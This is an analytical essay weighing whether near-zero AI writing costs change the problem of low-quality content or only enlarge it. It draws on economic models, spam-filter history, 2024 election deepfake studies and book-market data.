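*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the most general version of the claim about judging, covering AI work of all kinds. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation costs keep falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but verification costs fall much more slowly because they depend on human time and experience. Output therefore grows faster than people can check it, and releasing unverified work becomes profitable.

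Suppose a reader values an hour at $20 and needs five minutes to find out whether an article is sound, so checking it costs the reader $1.67. If the article cost $15 to write, its producer spent nine times as much as the reader. If it cost five cents, the reader spends 33 times as much as the producer, and each additional reader who checks it spends another $1.67.

Language models can check text as cheaply as they write it, but Catalini and colleagues think that relying on them produces false confidence, because the model that checks a text tends to have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. Suppose a checker misses ten out of a hundred false articles. A second checker with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes would miss about one of those ten. A second checker trained in much the same way might miss all ten, and two approvals would then look like much better evidence than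 they are. The argument is theoretical, and how much it matters depends on how similar the models' mistakes are, which can differ from one kind of text to another. Catalini and colleagues also expect some relief from tools that condense an AI system's behavior into signals an expert can check quickly, and from cryptographic records of where a piece of work came from.

They also point out that the first popular AI products did well where people could check results in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. A lot of weak text is just as easy to judge. A reader who wants to descale a kettle can see almost at once when an article contains nothing useful. If a guide to a benefits form gets one deadline wrong, the error is much harder to catch, because the guide reads like a correct one and the reader would have to look up the rules. The premise about judging is therefore strongest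 for text with hidden faults and weak for text that is obviously empty.

### Does cheaper AI favor weak text?

AI makes good text cheaper as well as weak text, so weak text won't necessarily gain on good text even if judging remains expensive. Zhang and Zhang (2025) try to fill this gap in the argument with a mathematical model in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. Their market contains many producers, one dominant platform that decides what to promote, and consumers who can pay to check what they read. Each producer makes either high-quality or low-quality content, and both kinds require some AI and some skilled human labor. Zhang and Zhang define low-quality content more narrowly than usual, as material that may mislead people and does harm.

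The result depends on how easily producers can replace labor with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Zhang and Zhang assume that *σ* is above 1 for weak content, where AI mostly replaces people. For good content they assume that it is below 1, because AI helps skilled people there but cannot do their part of the work. Let *r* be the price of AI, *w* the wage of skilled labor, and *δ* the weight of AI in production. From their equations, the amount a producer spends on AI for each dollar spent on labor is

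(*δ*/(1 − *δ*))^*σ* × (*w*/*r*)^(*σ* − 1)

When AI gets cheaper, *w*/*r* rises. If *σ* is above 1, AI's share of the producer's costs grows, and further price cuts save more and more. If *σ* is below 1, labor's share grows, and further cuts save less and less.

Zhang and Zhang's simulation shows how large the difference can be. By default, it sets *σ* at 1.5 for weak content and 0.75 for good content, with AI weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and makes labor eight times as expensive as AI. With these values, AI accounts for 88% of the cost of weak content and 27% of the cost of good content. The table shows what the model's cost formula implies if the price of AI falls by 90%. Its last row changes one assumption, so that AI can replace skilled labor in good content as easily as in weak content.

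| Kind of content | Elasticity of substitution | Fall in production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.5 | 88% |
| Good, as Zhang and Zhang assume | 0.75 | 40% |
| Good, if AI can replace skilled labor | 1.5 | 78% |

Under the original assumptions, even free AI would reduce the cost of good content by only 72%, because people would still have to do part of the work. Once AI can replace them, that minimum cost disappears and weak content loses most of its advantage.

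Zhang and Zhang present the advantage of weak content as a direct consequence of the two elasticities, but it also depends on the weights. If the two weights are swapped and AI costs as much as labor, AI makes up 28% of the cost of weak content and 61% of the cost of good content. A small fall in the price of AI would then help good content more. Their conclusion is safer over the long run, because with these elasticities a large enough fall in the price always favors weak content.

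Zhang and Zhang go on to argue that cheaper AI makes society worse off, which they call the "paradox of AI progress". For this to hold, the harm from additional weak content must outweigh the benefit of cheaper good content. Their simulation clearly supports only the claim that cheaper AI increases weak content's share of what consumers see. Weighted by how heavily the platform promoted it, that share was 95% when the price of AI was 0.6 and 57% when it was 1.4. But the correlation between the price of AI and social welfare was only 0.167 across twenty combinations of settings, which could easily arise by chance. The two elasticities are also built into the simulation, so it cannot test whether they are realistic, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they did not estimate their parameters from real data.

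Whether the assumption about good content will hold as models improve depends on what makes a text good. Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests on short literary passages suggest that AI can already replace skilled labor in at least some prose. But a person still has to interview a reluctant witness or test a crochet pattern, even if a model can write up the result well. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) makes a broader assumption, that AI content costs less than human work but may be worse or better. If it becomes better, cheap writing would produce a surplus of good texts, and the main complaint would be dilution.

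*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) also describes a distortion, but one that doesn't depend on AI being bad at difficult work. In its model, creators on a platform choose between writing by hand and using a shared AI model, and in equilibrium none strictly prefers to write by hand. Unless the AI model is perfectly trained, the resulting mix of content differs from the paper's benchmark, whatever payments of the kind studied the platform offers. The distortion arises because many creators rely on the same imperfect model, even if each text is acceptable.

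Weak text that is cheap to produce must also earn something. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, show that whether it does depends on how a platform divides its money. Suppose a platform shares a fixed sum of 1 in proportion to quality, and ten creators each offer work of quality 0.5, for a total of 5. A newcomer can then profit from a small contribution if the first bit of quality costs less than 1/5, or 0.2, per unit. Someone whose cost is 0.3 stays out, while someone who uses AI to cut that cost to 0.01 enters. Entry here depends on the newcomer's cost of making weak content, as the shift view predicts.

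If the platform pays only the best few creators, a newcomer with the same costs as everyone else cannot expect a profit at any level of quality. A search engine works somewhat like this, since few people look past the first page of results. But the proof only holds if everyone has the same costs, and for now a newcomer with AI may be competing against people who write without it. The last premise is therefore more plausible where every view earns a little money than where a few creators earn nearly all of it.

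### Audiences too small to pay a writer

Lower thresholds also allow niche works that readers want. Kommers and colleagues think that unmet demand for such works partly explains why AI slop spreads. Economists call the balance between the benefit of such variety and the cost of producing it "optimum product diversity". By changing that balance, AI may give small audiences works they have never had. This supports the idea that near-zero writing cost makes a real difference, though in this account the difference is a benefit. Kommers and colleagues also mention less welcome uses, such as propaganda and pointless reports at work.

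Forty readers of a free web page would bring in 20 cents at the assumed advertising rate, enough to cover five cents of writing but not a dollar of other costs. If each of them paid $3 for a mystery set among beekeepers, the $120 would easily cover both. Very small audiences are therefore most likely to get new work if they pay for it directly, or if somebody writes it for reasons other than money.

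A podcast company called Inception Point AI claims to serve such audiences already. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, an episode costs $1 and needs only 20 listeners to make a profit, which implies that each listener brings in five cents, ten times the rate assumed above for a page view. Its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, says it can now cover subjects that were "never commercially viable before", and its shows include local pollen reports. About 175,000 episodes had attracted 12 million downloads, an average of about 69 each, though that average doesn't show how many found no audience. For Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI*, a reviewer listened to 19 episodes and heard startling groans, randomly repeated words and basic facts padded out with metaphors. Downloads show that people were curious enough to try an episode,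 but not that they got what they came for, though a pollen report may well satisfy its listeners.

Evaluating content also costs more per reader when the audience is small. If an expert charges $100 to check a guide that 100,000 people will use, the check costs a tenth of a cent per reader. For a guide with forty readers, it costs $2.50 per reader, far more than the writing did. Forty readers may also leave too few ratings to warn later readers about a mistake.

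## The argument that this is the old problem on a larger scale

Supporters of the continuity view doubt that the cost of writing was ever what protected readers. Their argument rests on these premises:

1. Weak text was already far more plentiful than anyone could read.
2. Attention and distribution limit what people see, and the supply of text does not.
3. Cheap entry also lets in good work that gatekeepers would have missed.
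4. Filters have adapted after each earlier flood.
5. Generative AI therefore enlarges a familiar problem, and familiar remedies still suit it.

### More than anyone could read

In the early 1700s, poor writers around London's Grub Street produced pamphlets, satires and sensational stories as fast as they could sell them. Samuel Johnson, who had earned his living among them early in his career, defined the street's name as a term for "mean production" in his 1755 dictionary. Béchard notes in Scientific American that Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. Readers could not have kept up with all of it even then, and later readers fell much further behind.

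Someone who spends eight hours a day reading, at five minutes an article, can read 96 articles. In 2009, Demand Media alone produced about 4,000 articles and videos a day. If every content farm had multiplied its output by a hundred, this reader would still have read 96 articles a day, and would have noticed a difference only if those articles got worse.

This reasoning works for people who choose from a large stock, but some people have to deal with everything they receive. The editor of a small magazine can read 50 stories a month, but 500 would be ten times the work. Supporters of the continuity view can reply that editors have always protected themselves by restricting who may submit and when. But these restrictions also turn away some good writers, so the extra text does harm even if the editor never reads it.

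### Whether attention is the limit

The premise about attention rests mainly on research on misinformation, a narrower subject that overlaps with low-quality content. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that a larger supply of false stories would spread further only if people wanted more of them than they could already find, and saw no sign of such unmet demand. False stories are easy to find and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions does most of the reading, because they seek these stories out.

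Simon and colleagues gave a similar answer to the fear that AI would make false stories more convincing. They argued that most people get their news from a handful of well-known outlets and would never see the improved versions. AI can also improve reliable news, which is far more common. It would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance between them. Their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they did not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

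The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion about disinformation. In Normal Tech's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". Anyone could already type a false claim, and the hard part was getting it in front of people. However, in their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they accept that AI makes some harms worse and that current defenses against them fall short.

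The argument from demand is weaker for ordinary slop than for misinformation. Someone who wants to believe that a vaccine is dangerous will seek out pages that agree, and one such page does about as well as another. Someone who looks up how to descale a kettle wants a good article, and gets a bad one because a search engine or feed put it there. Slop therefore draws on the ordinary demand for useful text, which is enormous. Attention still limits how much of it people read in total, but the share of their reading that is weak depends on how well search engines and feeds filter out bad articles.

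### What happened in the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections tested forecasts about misinformation, because many countries voted after convincing AI tools had become widely available. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases that WIRED had collected from that year's campaigns around the world. Half of the uses were not deceptive. For each of the 39 that were, they estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. According to Reason, the estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars, and one video in the collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

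These figures show that any campaign could have afforded the fakes people noticed in 2024. They are less informative about mass production. At $300 each, 39 fakes cost under $12,000, but 10,000 would cost $3 million, and AI could remove most of that expense. A collection of known cases would also probably miss thousands of dull articles on obscure websites.

The most notorious fake of the American campaign was a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the tactic on that scale. AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, although deepfakes seemed to increase hostility between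 the parties.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) judge that the forecast has held up. They stress how hard it is to reach voters who are already overwhelmed with messages. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the US presidential campaign, and experiments generally find that political advertising changes few minds. But they make two concessions that matter for low-quality content. They assume that cheaper production of polished material helps dishonest producers more than news organizations, which have reputations to protect. They also accept that AI content could have a stronger effect on subjects where little other information circulates. If only three web pages explain a benefits form, thirty new ones that get it wrong could easily crowd them out.

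In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, Schneier agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan's findings, arguing that people share political material largely to signal which side they are on. But he and Sanders provided some of the main arguments for the shift view. The two positions are compatible because a court clerk can't ignore a filing the way voters can ignore a fake video.

Researchers disagree more about why AI had so little effect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) rejects explanations based on cost, quality and distribution, which it attributes to Simon and colleagues and Kapoor and Narayanan, among others. It finds that influencers and political consultants mostly kept their use of AI obvious or promotional, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If that is right, AI's small effect in 2024 is less reassuring about slop, because the anonymous owner of 200 websites has no consultant's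 reputation to protect and can abandon the sites and start again.

Distribution may not stay fixed either. A platform safety specialist wrote in the Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that the mechanisms for spreading content had changed little, so AI mostly helped people do old kinds of harm. Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) disagrees, arguing that opportunities for distribution have expanded while production costs collapsed. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also report in *Industrialized Deception* that the threat has changed since their 2024 survey, partly because AI content has improved. The 2023 forecasts were right about the 2024 elections, but those elections tested only the tools and platforms of the time.

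### More attempts, more successes

Jason Crawford has "no praise for slop itself" and regards it as the waste product of a process that also yields good work. His Roots of Progress essay lists seven benefits of cheaper creation: more experiments, fewer gatekeepers, easier starts for beginners, more time for a work to find its audience, more work for niche tastes, more variety of form and less dependence on investors. Twelve publishers rejected Harry Potter before one accepted it, and Crawford wonders how many good books never found a publisher. His own newsletter had about 50 subscribers for its first two and a half years and later passed 50,000.

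Both examples are about the cost of publishing. J.K. Rowling had already written her book when the publishers turned it down, and Crawford wrote the newsletter for years without much of an audience. Both cared enough to write the work, but language models let people publish text that nobody cared enough to write. The examples therefore support the continuity view's account of the past better than its forecast.

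Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, turned the case for experiments into an economic model and applied it to recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. In the model, an investor can't see what a song will really earn, *y*, and has to rely on an estimate:

*y*′ = *y* + *ν*

Here *ν* is the investor's error. The investor releases the song if the estimate *y*′ is higher than the cost of bringing it to market. When that cost falls from *T* to *T*′, the investor also releases songs with estimates between *T*′ and *T*.

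Investors misjudge songs as publishers misjudge manuscripts, so some of these additional songs turn out to be hits. If investors never made mistakes, the additional songs would all earn less than any song already on sale, and listeners would gain little from them. Aguiar and Waldfogel compare the effect of lower costs to drawing more times from an urn of possible products.

To measure the difference, Aguiar and Waldfogel used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate what American listeners would have lost if only a third of the new songs had been available. In one version they kept the songs that had actually done best, and in the other the songs investors would have expected to do best. The loss to consumers was nearly 20 times as large in the second version, because many of the songs investors would have rejected were popular. They call the exercise an illustration and warn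 that the result depends heavily on how well investors can predict quality.

The result also depends on where the additional attempts come from. Suppose publishers used to release 1,000 books a year, of which 2% were very good, and another 9,000 now appear. The table gives three possible success rates for the additional books. Its last column assumes that someone spends five minutes checking whether each of them is promising, which costs $15,000 in total at the earlier rate of $20 an hour.

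| Success rate of the extra 9,000 books | Extra good books | Books per good one, old and new together | Checking cost per extra good book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as before | 180 | 50 | $83 |
| 0.5% | 45 | 154 | $333 |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 478 | About $16,700 |

If a good book gives 5,000 readers $2 worth of enjoyment each beyond its price, it is worth $10,000 to them. The additional books are then well worth checking at a success rate of 2%, and even at 0.5%, when good books are three times as rare on the shelf. At 0.01%, more attempts still produce more good books, but finding them costs more than readers gain.

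AI probably draws on both kinds of pool. A nurse with a good story but no free evenings may now finish a novel, and editors could not have predicted its quality any better than that of other first novels. A business that orders 10,000 articles to fill advertising space knows that most of them will be poor. This is close to the case where investors make no mistakes and additional products add little. Predictably bad text may at least be easier to filter out, if the filter can detect the signs that are obvious to the text's producer.

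In music, listeners did find the additional hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite earlier research in which independent labels and new artists took a growing share of the bestselling releases. Traditional radio could play only a few songs, and *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* points to internet radio and online reviewers as new ways to discover others. A listener can also reject a song in thirty seconds, much faster than a reader can find the wrong deadline in a guide.

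### Email spam as a test

Spam is the best precedent for the premise about filters, because it cost almost nothing to send and came close to filling every inbox. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how much of it worked. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of the messages. People who clicked on an advertisement for a pharmacy reached a harmless copy of its website, where the checkout button produced an error. The researchers counted attempts to buy as sales, which may slightly overstate sales. Their data covered 26 days of the pharmacy campaign.

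| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The spammers thus needed about 12.4 million messages for each sale. The 28 orders would have brought in roughly $2,700. At the going rate of about $80 per million messages, less than a hundredth of a cent each, hiring someone to send them would have cost nearly $28,000, ten times the income. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising their own business, since they could use the hijacked computers without paying that rate.

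Filters were one reason for the poor results. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send messages to their own test accounts. About one in 14,600 of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter at the researchers' university department let through one in 760. If every recipient had been as well protected as Gmail's users, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of those would have had to lead to a visit to explain the 10,522 visits. Most visitors therefore probably had weaker filters or clicked on messages in their junk folders. These rates come from one campaign, and they don't show how much genuine mail the filters threw away, because the test messages were all spam.

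The spammers adapted too. When mail servers began blocking known addresses, they moved to networks of hijacked computers. When filters began recognizing repeated wording, they used templates that made each message slightly different. They also sent more spam, over 120 billion messages a day by 2008 according to one estimate. Filters kept most of it away from readers, but spammers kept sending it.

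That protection was expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. They add that the losses would have been much greater if companies had not invested in filters. Spam therefore supports both the continuity view's claim that filters can make a flood of junk bearable and the shift view's complaint that the people who cause it leave the cost to others.

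### Why slop is harder to filter than spam

A filter has to improve as fast as the supply of weak text grows if readers are to notice no change. Let *R* be the number of weak texts for every good one, *m* the share of weak texts that the filter lets through, and *h* the share of good texts that it lets through. For each good text, readers then meet

*Rm*/*h* weak ones

Suppose there are ten weak texts for every good one. A filter that passes 1% of the weak texts and 95% of the good ones leaves readers with about one weak text for every ten good ones. If the supply of weak text grows a hundredfold, the same filter leaves more than ten weak texts for every good one. To restore the old ratio, the filter would have to pass only 0.01% of weak texts without blocking any more good ones. Gmail's filter passed less than 0.01% of spam from the Storm botnet, so such a rate is possible for spam.

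Spam was easier to catch partly because hardly anyone who received the pharmacy's advertisements had asked for them. A filter could discard almost all such messages without judging the quality of the pills. But a person who searches for help with a benefits form has asked for a guide, and a bad guide matches the request as well as a good one, so the filter has to check whether the guide is right.

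Spam filters could also use the sender's reputation. Of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single widely used blacklist at some point during the experiment, most of them before they received their orders. Panda similarly lowered the ranking of whole sites. But a slop producer can buy a publication with a good reputation, as Brown Brothers Media did, and use it until the reputation is gone.

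A spammer had to persuade someone to buy, and only 28 of the 10,522 visits led to a sale. A page that carries advertising can earn money as soon as someone opens it, even if the reader dislikes it and leaves, but it earns much less per visit. At $5 per thousand views, those visits would have brought in about $53, compared with $2,700 from the pharmacy's sales. Slop therefore needs far more visitors than spam did to earn the same amount, which makes its producers more dependent on the search engines and social networks that send them. A platform can reduce their income by showing their pages to fewer people.

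A spam filter can also leave an inbox empty, whereas a search engine nearly always ranks some page first. If every page on a subject is poor, even the best ranking system can only pick the least bad one. Better filters help readers as long as somebody is still writing good pages, and those writers need enough readers or income to continue.

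## What each view predicts and how to tell them apart

Supporters of the shift view say that near-zero writing costs make low-quality content a different kind of problem, but they mean at least three different things by this. The editor of a small magazine, for example, might receive 50 stories a month and have time to read 100.

The mildest meaning of "change" is a *faster rate*. Monthly submissions used to rise by five a year and now rise by 15. The editor works longer hours, and more of the same kind of help, such as a second reader, would solve the problem.

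A *threshold* is a point past which a small change in causes makes a market behave differently. An editor who can read 100 stories a month keeps up when 99 arrive. If 110 arrive each month, ten are left over, and after a year the backlog is 120 stories. Writers wait longer for an answer, until the editor stops accepting work from strangers.

A *new mechanism* is a cause of trouble that earlier remedies don't address. Suppose an editor used to reject half the stories after one page because the prose was clumsy. Once a language model has polished the prose on every first page, the editor has to read each story to the end to find out whether it has a plot, so hiring more people to read first pages won't help.

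Part of the dispute comes from people making different claims. Jason Crawford's forecast that better discovery tools will cope with slop allows for slop being published much faster, and denies only that the old kind of remedy has stopped working. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the difficulty of writing used to offer protection and no longer does, which is closer to describing a new mechanism. Both views could be right about different channels. Someone looking up how to descale a kettle may notice only a few more bad pages, while the editor has passed the point where the old remedies work.

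Each meaning calls for a different response. Existing filters can handle a faster rate if they grow with it. A threshold makes early action important because the damage may be hard to undo. A new mechanism requires a new remedy.

### A gradual change with an abrupt result

*An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how a threshold could arise. In the model, each provider publishes one item per period and chooses whether to put effort into it. Each consumer views a fixed fraction of the items and chooses whether to search for good ones or take whatever comes. Providers earn the same amount per view regardless of quality. The table lists the variables, with values from one of the paper's simulations.

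| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of providers, and so of items per period | 20 |
| *n* | Number of consumers | 100 |
| *σ* | Fraction of the items each consumer views | 0.5 |
| *b* | Extra benefit to a consumer of a good item over a weak one | 3 |
| *c* | Cost to a consumer of searching, per period | 2 |
| *k* | Cost to a provider of making a good item | 2 |
| *r* | Provider's income per view | 1 |

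The share of providers who make an effort, *x*, and the share of consumers who search, *y*, also change over time. People on each side gradually copy those who are doing better.

Searching pays best when there are just enough good items to fill a consumer's attention, which happens when *x* equals *σ*. If good items are more common than that, picking at random works nearly as well. If they are rarer, even a careful search turns up few of them. At the best point, searching brings a consumer an extra benefit of *mσ*(1 − *σ*)*b*, so the threshold is

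*c* = *mσ*(1 − *σ*)*b*

If the search cost is above this threshold, nobody gains from searching, whatever the mix of items. The threshold is 15 with the values above. The next table shows the model's results as the search cost rises and everything else stays the same.

| Cost of searching | Providers who make an effort | Consumers who search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 73% | 2.9% |
| 14 | 53% | 2.1% |
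| 16 | None | None |

Quality declines slowly as the cost rises from 2 to 14, and then good content disappears. Before that point, a few selective readers are enough to reward providers who make an effort.

Chujyo and colleagues call the last row "collapse", meaning that no provider makes an effort and no consumer searches. Twenty items still appear every period, and each consumer still views ten of them, but every item is weak.

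Collapse is also hard to reverse, because it is always a stable state in the model. A provider who makes an effort gets no extra views if nobody is searching, and a searcher finds nothing if no provider makes an effort. Good content would not return by itself even if the cost of searching fell from 16 back to 2. A group would have to change its behavior together, though in the simulations a fairly small one was often enough. Researchers can use this to test whether AI pushed publishing past a threshold or only increased the rate of low-quality content. If magazines that closed to strangers reopen as soon as submissions fall, the change was probably only one of rate.

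In the model, AI could move the market toward collapse or away from it. Cheaper writing has no direct effect, because weak items already cost nothing to make. Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI could raise search costs by adding to the material that competes for attention. But if AI tools make good items easier to find, as supporters of the continuity view expect, the market moves away from collapse under the same equation.

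The number of providers is fixed too, and consumers view a fixed fraction of the items, so they would read twice as much if twice as much appeared, which is unrealistic. If each consumer viewed ten items however many there were, doubling the number of providers to 40 would raise the threshold from 15 to 22.5. A larger supply would then make collapse less likely, unless it also made searching harder. It is therefore more important to measure how hard it is to search than to count the texts.

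*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* contains a threshold of another sort. In its model, AI content makes the market more cluttered, and each consumer loses

*β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

where *D* is the amount of AI content, *η* scales it, and *β* measures how much clutter bothers people. When *β* is 0.5, total welfare rises steadily as AI content spreads. At intermediate values it rises and then falls, and at 2.5 or more further growth in AI content reduces it sharply. The paper assumes these values of *β*, so the result shows that the same fall in costs could help one market and harm another, but not which of them real readers are in.

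### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about six things that researchers can measure.

| Measure | Continuity view | Shift view |
|---|---|---|
| Volume against the earlier trend | A jump like those after earlier inventions, which slows as profits fall | Growth far above the trend, which continues even when each text earns very little |
| Share of attention as well as of supply | Weak text gains a large share of supply but a much smaller share of attention | Its share of attention rises too, because filters fall behind |
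| Earnings of human producers | Losses mainly for people whose work is easy to replace | Losses for makers of good work as well |
| Whether fluent writing still predicts quality | Less than before, but reputation and other signs take over | Hardly at all, with no equally cheap sign to replace it |
| Whether existing filters suffice | Yes, after a delay and some adjustment | No, even after substantial improvement |
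| Whether institutions must charge, cap or close | In a few places, and usually for a short time | In many places, and permanently |

The supply of machine-written text can differ a great deal from the attention it gets. Visokay and colleagues sort websites by PageRank, which uses links to estimate how much time a person clicking at random would spend on each site. Across their samples from 2019 to 2026, the best-connected group of sites held 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of this estimated exposure. Suppose 5% of pages in that group were machine-written, compared with 30% of pages everywhere else. Machine text would then make up 29% of all pages but 22% of exposure. Real readers don't click at random, so records of what people open would be better evidence, though usually only platforms have them.

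Average earnings can mislead in a similar way. If 1,000 human authors with one book each share $1 million, the average is $1,000 per book. Adding 2,000 AI books that nobody buys lowers the average to $333, although no human author earns less. Researchers therefore have to track the same authors' earnings over time.

Losses for human producers fit both views, since earlier inventions also put people out of work. In a marketplace for images, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI crowded out other work while the quality and variety of what was sold increased. The distribution of losses is better evidence than their total. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* predicts a gap just above the best quality that AI can reach, because writers at that level aren't enough better than AI to cover their higher costs. They either start using AI or leave, while the most skilled remain. If the money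 were simply spread over more titles, losses would be more even.

Entry fees and caps are also ambiguous evidence, because free entry can lower quality even without AI. Zhu and colleagues model a market in which any number of equally able creators can compete for a fixed total reward of 1. With *n* creators, each earns 1/*n* on average and can't afford to spend more than that. If quality *q* costs *q*² to produce, average quality can be no higher than 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 creators and 0.01 for 10,000. They also prove that a platform can improve quality by charging for entry and adding the fees to the reward. The argument applies equally to human writers, so a new fee supports the shift view only if the institution managed without one during earlier floods of content and can't drop it once its filters improve. Readers may also care less about average quality than about the quality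 of the best works, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a separate goal.

The continuity view's prediction about filters needs a deadline, because if its supporters can always ask for more time, no failure can count against it. Google took about five years to act against Demand Media, and the same period after ChatGPT's release ends in November 2027, so a filter that fails in 2026 is only weak evidence against the view. The shift view also needs a deadline when its supporters place the threshold somewhere in the future. Both sides could fix this by saying in advance which filter they mean, how much low-quality text it may let through, and by when.

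### Why a jump in volume decides nothing

Volume is the easiest of the six measures to observe but the least informative, because the numbers of self-published books and new music releases had multiplied before language models were available. Alarm about mass-produced culture is no better as evidence. Kommers and colleagues note that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked such "kitsch" in 1939, and that two of his examples, Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures, later became respected.

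How much of an increase to attribute to AI also depends on how much publishing would have grown without it. According to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), between 80,000 and 100,000 new ebooks a month appeared on Amazon until mid-2021, and about 120,000 by late 2022. If that growth had continued in a straight line, there would have been 160,000 to 200,000 a month by late 2025. The actual figure was around 300,000, so AI could account for 100,000 to 140,000 of them, or fewer if growth was already accelerating before ChatGPT. The jump doesn't appear in counts of ISBNs, the identification numbers that traditional publishers use, because many self-published ebooks don't have them.

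Even a precise count of additional texts doesn't measure their value. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) compare several possibilities in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. If twice as many books appear with the same distribution of quality, the average stays the same and the hundredth-best book gets better. If the number of books stays the same and average quality falls, the hundredth-best book gets worse. If the number rises and the average falls, whether the hundredth-best book gets better or worse depends on which effect is larger.

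They illustrate the last case with 200,000 books before language models and a million afterwards. The later books' average quality is lower by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the number of good books, those at least two standard deviations above the old average, rises from about 4,550 to 6,210. The number of outstanding books, those at least three above it, falls from about 270 to 233. Supporters of either view could therefore find evidence in the same market by looking at different levels of quality.

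### Obstacles to inference and designs that meet them

**Detector error.** A detector's error rates change over time, so a correction based on old rates can be wrong. The detector in the earlier example caught 72.5% of machine text and flagged 18.1% of pages when the true share was 20%. Suppose newer models write less recognizably, and the detector now catches only half of their text. It will flag 13.6% of pages, and a researcher who corrects for error using the old rates will report that the share of machine text has fallen to 13.4%, even though it is still 20%.

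Visokay and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating false positives separately for different languages, lengths and types of site, and by using a second detector that works on a different principle. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. But on known machine text the detectors tended to miss the same passages, which makes the final estimate somewhat too low. Visokay and colleagues also allow for a change in the detectors' performance after 2021, but it's impossible to tell from the web pages alone whether the detectors have become less sensitive or machine text has become rarer, so the researchers have to assume that any change in sensitivity is fairly small.

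Researchers could replace much of that assumption with measurement by regularly testing the detectors on new material. Every few months, they could write pages with the models then in common use, edit some of them as ordinary users would, and mix them with pages from before 2022. Running the detectors on this collection would give new error rates for each period. Some questions can also be studied without detectors. Reimers and Waldfogel check whether books are used less in the Amazon categories where releases grew fastest, although a category can grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

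**Self-selection.** People who use AI differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 experienced authors sell 100 copies each and 100 beginners sell ten each, and AI has no effect on anyone's sales. If ten of the experienced authors and 50 of the beginners use it, AI books will sell an average of 25 copies and the others about 68. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that AI reduces sales.

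Reimers and Waldfogel partly address this problem by comparing books by the same author, which removes much of the difference between AI books and others. But authors may still save AI for the books they care about least. A stronger design would offer a random half of a large group of writers free access to a model and training in how to use it, then record everything both halves published. The comparison should include people who ignored the offer, since leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. This would show how AI affects the writers who use it, but not how it affects a whole market, because the two halves would compete for the same readers. To measure the market effect, a bookshop could make the offer in randomly chosen genres and compare sales, earnings and reader satisfaction with those in the other genres.

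Platforms often change their rules when AI arrives. Amazon, for example, began limiting how many books an author can upload per day, so its later figures reflect both AI and the limit. The art website DeviantArt is a clearer case. On November 11, 2022, it introduced an AI image generator and began treating members' art as training data by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found that digital artists then published 21% fewer works relative to makers of physical crafts. The competition may have discouraged them, or they may not have wanted their work used for training. Both changes happened on the same day, so timing alone can't separate these explanations.

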